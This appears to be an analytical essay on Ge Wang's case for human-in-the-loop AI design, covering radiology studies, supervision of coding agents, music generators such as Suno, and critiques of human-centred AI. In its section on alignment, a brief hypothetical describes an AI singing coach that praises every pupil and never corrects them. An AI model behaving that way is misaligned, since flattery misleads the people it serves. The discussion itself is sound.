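Their 2026 analysis does not strengthen the case much. People alone and AI alone performed more alike on creation tasks than on decision tasks. The researchers link better results, compared with the stronger partner alone, to a division of labor in which people and AI handle different parts of the task. This fits Wang's second principle, breaking up the task, better than it fits the idea that creative work is special. But the link is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of this kind.

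The 2026 analysis also excluded studies that measured only people's experience of the work. If a songwriter working with an AI produces a song that judges rate slightly below one the AI wrote alone, the comparison counts as a loss, even if that is the song the songwriter wanted to write.

### Seeing the steps and understanding the model

Wang argues for transparency on the grounds that people can act at a step only if the system shows them enough to decide what to do next. This is true, but a system can show the steps of a task without showing how its model works. ISSE's users, for example, could correct a bad separation without knowing what had caused it.

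*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) classifies explanation as a supporting layer that can make a system easier to interpret without giving anyone meaningful control over it. For example, a rejected loan applicant can receive a clear explanation of the decision and still be unable to change it.

For a musician, seeing the steps is usually enough, because they can hear whether the result is good. A doctor can't check a diagnosis that way and needs some reason to believe or doubt it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations provide that reason in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses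 with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. But GPT-4 itself was also right more often when it produced the reasoning, 80% of the time rather than 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases in which its answer was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. Whether the explanation was correct also had little effect on them. The list of five did harm when its top diagnosis was wrong, because radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong diagnosis presented plainly.

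### How imperfect can the algorithm be?

Wang says that a system with a person in the loop only has to make meaningful progress before the next interaction point, and that doing less at each step may even help. An experiment by Dell'Acqua, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes, gives this some odd support. Recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect read résumés more carefully and performed better than recruiters with a high-quality AI, apparently because the weaker AI kept them paying attention.

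But the person has to notice the errors. The same paper describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Wekinator can get by with a small network because a wrong note, unlike a missed tumor, is obvious and easy to fix.

One alternative is to choose which cases a person sees. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, where he presented the idea, help from an uncertain AI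 had made doctors perform worse. The algorithm can be imperfect under his proposal, as long as it can identify when it is likely to be wrong.

### Where a person should step in when the task takes hours

In Wang's examples the machine works briefly and then waits for the person, but AI agents now carry out long series of actions on their own. The evaluation organization METR measures this by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as nearly five hours. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

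"Granularity is a virtue" can't mean that a person should approve every step of a long task. If an agent takes 400 actions and a person spends 15 seconds on each, the approvals take 100 minutes. Approval also helps only if the person can tell a bad action from a good one, and after the first hundred they may well have stopped checking.

People who use coding agents seem to learn on their own to watch and step in rather than approve each step. Early in 2026 Anthropic studied how people supervise its agent Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary by CFA UK. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, though The Decoder notes that the increase was small. Anthropic's figures don't show that these users' projects turned out better, so some of the change may be impatience.

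It is better to put interaction points where the person knows something the agent doesn't, or where a mistake would be hard to undo, than to simply add more steps. Suppose a small theater asks an agent to build a booking site. The theater should decide how long to hold unpaid seats, and the agent can easily ask about this before starting work. The agent should also ask before it deletes the old customer list. Automatic tests should check whether the site adds up ticket prices correctly, because they will catch more errors than a theater manager reading code.

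The agent can choose some of these points itself. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This spares people from watching all the time, but the hidden premise in Wang's argument then has to hold for the agent instead of the person. The agent has to recognize which choices its user would want to make, and if it makes one of them without asking, the user may not find out until the work is finished.

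## The value of making things, and how the essay has been received

Wang's third complaint against the Big Red Button is that people often value the process of making something as well as the product. In the essay, which Stanford HAI published, he calls this perhaps the most important of the three complaints. It would hold even if keeping a person in the loop never improved measured performance. People who could buy a ready-made meal still cook because they enjoy turning raw ingredients into food. People also still sing, play and compose, even though they can listen to more recorded music than ever, much of it superb. If people value the process, full automation can take away something of value even when the product is perfect. How often it does depends on who is using the system and what they want from it.

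### Someone who only wants background music

Suppose a baker makes a two-minute video about sourdough and needs a cheerful tune behind it. She has never wanted to compose and would otherwise have bought a track from a music library. A system that gives her a suitable tune at the press of a button takes away nothing she valued, and any controls beyond length and mood would be a chore.

Li Xiaobing, who heads the music AI department at the Central Conservatory of Music in Beijing, thinks many people are in her position. Li told 胡, 李 and colleagues (2026), in *【视频】专访中央音乐学院教授李小兵*, that AI will greatly increase the supply of music for short videos, advertisements, games and sleep. Many users of such music don't care whether AI was involved, as long as the music is suitable, cheap and quick to get.

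Wang sorts activities by kind, with driving and clerical work on one side and music on the other. The example of the baker suggests that the division depends on the person and the occasion. Some people love driving, and many songwriters have written jingles for money. This view fits Wang's fourth principle, that every situation has its own balance, better than his examples do.

Someone other than the user may still lose out. The composer who used to write library tracks loses income, and therefore some of their time for composing. Gupta cites research by Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and H. Tai Lam of UCLA on an online marketplace that began to allow AI-generated images. Total sales rose 39% and variety improved, but the number of human-made images and of active human producers fell sharply. Wang's argument is about the person using the tool, so it doesn't cover this kind of loss.

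### Nobody has to stop playing

Automation removes the process of making only from the songs the machine generates, so someone with a song generator on their phone can still pick up a guitar. Wang's own examples support this. Ready-made meals did not end home cooking, and he says the joy of making music has lasted through radio, recording and streaming. He offers this as evidence that people value the process, but it is also evidence that the process can survive a century of easy access to the product. He gives no figures for how many people play, so the number could still have fallen sharply.

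Wang has since given two answers to this objection. One is that abilities atrophy. In his 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, he said that people writing a book work out what they want to say as they write, and lose that if AI writes for them. In 2025 he granted that prompting would be a new kind of muscle, but asked which others would waste away.

Wang describes two losses. The first is gradual, as a skill fades without practice. He offers no evidence for this, and it can't apply to the baker, who has no skill at composing to lose. It is more plausible for beginners. A teenager in their first month of guitar lessons puts in the most effort and gets the worst results, so they will be most tempted then to press a button and get a finished song.

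The second loss is immediate, and it affects the product too. Wang quotes Nick Shaheed, a doctoral student at Stanford's computer music center, who starts from the seed of an idea and finds the piece by trying it out and changing it. Without that work, Shaheed says, the music would be very different and probably worse. If so, no machine could spare him the work and still deliver the same piece, because the piece doesn't exist until he has done the work. This is a better argument than the one about fading skills, but it applies only to people who compose as Shaheed does. A composer like the Mozart of the film *Amadeus*, with whom Shaheed contrasts himself, would lose very little because he writes down music that is already complete in his head.

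Wang's other answer is that companies such as Suno sell music made without effort, so they have an interest in reducing that effort to zero. He says they claim to offer tools for making art but are creating a new generation of consumers. People are still free to play music, but a good deal of money and publicity now goes into encouraging them not to. Suno raised another $125 million in 2024, and Wang complains that voices like Suno's drown out other ideas of what people might want from AI.

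Whether Wang is right about consumers depends on what Suno's users did before. A guitarist who gives up writing songs becomes more of a consumer, while someone who had only listened and now types a few words and picks a result becomes slightly less of one. Wang gives no figures for either group. His own career also shows that a company can do well by getting people to play. He co-founded the music app company Smule, which has reached over 200 million users, according to his Stanford HAI profile.

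### From the guitarist's question to Suno

Wang traces all this back to a guitarist who asked him in 2001 what the point of an automatic composing machine would be. He has drawn slightly different lessons from the story. In 2023 he said he saw no reason to build such a machine when making music yourself is so joyful. In 2025 he said he still had no satisfying answer and dismissed "democratize music-making" as a hand-wavy one.

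That dismissal is too quick. Someone whose hands no longer work well enough to play the guitar may be glad of a machine that produces songs. Wang could reply that they would be better off with an instrument they can play, and Wekinator could help them build one that responds to small head movements, but some people in that position will still just want the song.

When he wrote the 2019 essay, Wang thought it might be a while before anyone had to decide where a robot songwriter belonged. The 2023 interview with Stanford HAI turns from music to AI research as a whole. In it, Wang doubted that people should automate whatever they can. He also questioned whether engineers should treat optimization as their highest virtue, and suggested human and planetary well-being instead. He was uneasy about the term "human-centered", which is in his institute's name, and said nobody had figured out what it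 meant. He leaned toward "humanistic" because he wasn't sure that humans deserved to be at the center of a planet they share with other life.

By January 2025, the robot songwriter had become a popular product, and Wang's tone was sharper. Suno's chief executive had said most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. Wang concedes this is partly true. Many musicians practice far more than they perform, and hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes. But he thinks the difficulty is often what makes the activity worthwhile. He compares Suno to a company that tells mountaineers climbing is unpleasant and sells them helicopter tickets to the summit.

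This is a good reply to the chief executive, since adding up the enjoyable minutes is a poor way to value a climb. It is less effective against the product, because hikers can ignore a helicopter and many of its passengers would never have climbed. Enough helicopters would still disturb the hikers, and Li expects something similar in music. In the interview with 胡 and colleagues, Li says the main problem is now that AI generates too much music, rather than whether it can generate music at all. Li also expects live performance and music with a personal story behind it to become scarcer and more valuable, which would benefit some musicians.

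Wang isn't asking for less technology. He quotes the composer John Cage, who wanted a computer that would give people more work to do. Wang also tells his students to build useless things that interest them. One student's program uses AI to detect "seductive" glances and responds with cheesy saxophone music.

Wang doesn't reject generated art either. He says he barely understands what it means for humans to make art, let alone AI, and that "there should be room for that, too", as long as people also keep room to labor at making art themselves. His disagreement with Suno is therefore about how much room each should get, and he doesn't say how to decide.

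### Gupta's reply

Utsav Gupta's article in The Stanford Daily responds to the 2025 essay and does not mention the 2019 one. Gupta argues that AI art is art as long as the use of AI does not erase human intention. He notes that a photographer does not carve the landscape and a DJ does not invent every sound, so much of their art lies in what they select, arrange and refuse. He admits that the comparison is limited, because a camera has not been trained on the archives of every earlier photographer. Li similarly says that in music, a creator's aesthetic judgment matters more than whether they entered every note by hand.

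If they are right, a generator removes one kind of doing and leaves room for another. Someone who listens to forty versions of a chorus and throws away thirty-nine has done something, and may have enjoyed it, but hasn't sung. For a person who loved singing, choosing among forty machine-sung choruses does little to make up for that, even if the result is art by anyone's definition. Gupta and Wang can both be right, because Gupta is mainly asking whether the work counts as art, and Wang is mainly asking what the work does for the person who makes it.

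Gupta and Wang disagree less than Gupta's headline, "AI art is art", suggests. Gupta proposes to judge AI-assisted work by five questions: where the human contribution is, what was disclosed, what was transformed, who was copied and who benefits. None directly addresses what the maker got out of making it, but he takes up Wang's point elsewhere, and thinks the helicopter comparison should lead people to demand AI art that requires more of the artist. Borrowing Wang's phrase, he writes that the least imaginative use of AI in The Stanford Daily's graphics section, which draws every illustration by hand, would be to replace a drawing with a faster machine-made one.

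### What Wang means by "align"

Wang ends the 2019 essay by asking how we want to live with more intelligent machines, rather than how to design them. He then asks how to "align" AI systems with the kind of world we would want to live in. AI researchers usually use "align" more narrowly, to mean getting a model to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Wang wants people to consider which goals and which systems are worth having.

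A system can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. A song generator that follows every instruction is aligned in the researchers' sense, but a school that buys it to replace choir practice may still be making a mistake in Wang's sense. Another school may have a good purpose for an AI singing coach, but the coach fails to pursue it if it praises every pupil and never corrects their pitch.

Wang later hosted a series of discussions with Vanessa Parli of HAI. The announcement for one of them, Stanford HAI's *Offscript with Ge Wang and Vanessa Parli* (2024), distinguishes intelligence, which is having the means to achieve what you desire, from wisdom, which is being able to assess both those desires and the means. Alignment in the researchers' sense mostly makes AI a more reliable means, but answering Wang's closing question requires wisdom.

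Wang doesn't say who "we" are. Suno's customers presumably want a world with Suno in it. Seeking the right balance in each situation may help a designer who has one kind of user in mind, but it won't settle what a school board should do when half the parents want the choir and the other half want the money spent on something else.

### Who has used the essay

Most of the traceable uses of the essay are at Stanford HAI itself. HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ge Wang* (2022) lists it as the accompanying article for a talk Wang gave on February 9, 2022. The talk had almost the same title, with "Artful" added before "Design", and in it Wang asked the same question about how we want to live with AI.

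The essay also appears in a list below Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* The entry describes systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, with the stated aim of making AI more accurate and reliable. That description matches part of Wang's practical case but omits the value of taking part, which he thought mattered most. The list consists of HAI pages that mention the phrase, so the essay's inclusion is not much of an endorsement.

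A large technology publisher has also made a shortened link to the essay, presumably for a book or course that recommends it. It is unclear how many scholarly works cite it.

### "AI in the loop" and the case for human control

Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) took issue with the phrase in Wang's title. It announced a conference on the theme that humans should be in charge and AI should be in the loop. According to the announcement, practitioners who talk of a "human in the loop" suggest a model that runs with minimal human influence, perhaps with someone consulted before a final decision. This criticism is fair when a person merely approves decisions, but it doesn't apply to Wang's essay, in which musicians train the instrument themselves and decide when it is finished.

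Russ Altman, one of the hosts, wanted human control to be the default, with autonomous AI only in rare, special circumstances. This is stricter than Wang's position, which sets no default. Altman also expected the speakers to disagree about whether "human-centered" can be turned into clear design principles or must be judged case by case. Wang does some of each. He gives three general principles, and in a fourth he sends the designer back to the particular case.

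Several conference speakers covered in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) made points close to Wang's. Maneesh Agrawala, a Stanford computer scientist, called unpredictable black boxes terrible interfaces because they force users to resort to trial and error. Saleema Amershi, lead author on a review of interactive machine learning that Wang recommends, wanted researchers to ask what people can do with models as well as what models can do. Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described a casino that replaced its bartenders with automated systems. The cocktail servers, whose own jobs had not been automated, then complained about poor drinks, slow service and smaller tips. Neither of HAI's articles on the conference mentions Wang or his essay.

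Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also spoke there. He has argued for human control since at least 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents to act on their users' interests without being asked. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in winter 2021, he had already objected that "human in the loop" often implies a "grudging acceptance" of human control, and offered his own slogan, "Humans in the group; computers in the loop."

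Shneiderman's main reason is that people are responsible for what automated systems do, so they must be able to anticipate it. He blames stock market flash crashes, the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters and other failures on designs that put autonomy first. Some of his remedies therefore lie outside the interface, such as activity logs modeled on flight recorders, reports of near misses and independent oversight. Wang's essay proposes no such measures, but mistakes in a laptop orchestra rarely need a formal investigation.

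Shneiderman comes closest to Wang when he discusses washing dishes. For older people, he suggests a small dishwasher built into the table or beside it, so that they can slide the plates in, rather than a robot that clears the table. He thinks this strengthens people's sense that they can manage for themselves. The example extends Wang's argument to a chore that few people enjoy, because people may want to stay able to do something even if they take no pleasure in it. Some older people would still prefer the robot after years of clearing tables.

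### A critique of human-centered AI

Mark Ryan, a researcher at Wageningen University and Research, rejects much of the thinking behind human-centered AI. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024) examined 20 texts on the approach, drawing on *The Order of Things*, in which the philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "man", as the modern sciences understand him, is a recent invention and may not last.

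Advocates of human-centered AI say that AI development currently centers on technology and should center on humans instead. Ryan replies that AI already centers on humans, and that nobody describes their own work as machine-centered. Ryan concludes that the advocates must mean their values are more human than other people's. To show that, they would need a fixed account of human nature, and people have used such accounts to treat outsiders as less than human.

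The point about labels is a good one. Suno gives people the songs they ask for, so it could call itself human-centered too, and the term can't settle Suno's dispute with Wang. The point about human nature is weaker against Wang's argument from process, which assumes only that some people value making music, not that making a song is more human than ordering one. Wang is more open to criticism when he tells Stanford HAI that he hopes his students' projects will come closer to "our shared human values", because Ryan can fairly ask whose values those are.

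Ryan also finds it odd that Shneiderman calls for a "Second Copernican Revolution" to put people at the center of AI, when the first is famous for removing them from the center of the universe. Seven months before Ryan's paper appeared, Wang had voiced similar unease about centering humans.

Ryan also objects that advocates of human-centered AI treat its spread as inevitable. One of them compares opting out to putting your head in the sand. Ryan suggests looking at technologies that societies have banned or seriously limited. Wang's closing question is compatible with such limits, because people who ask how they want to live with a machine may decide they don't want to live with it. But the 2019 essay gives no example of a task that should involve no AI, and Wang describes automating nothing as one of two extremes to avoid.
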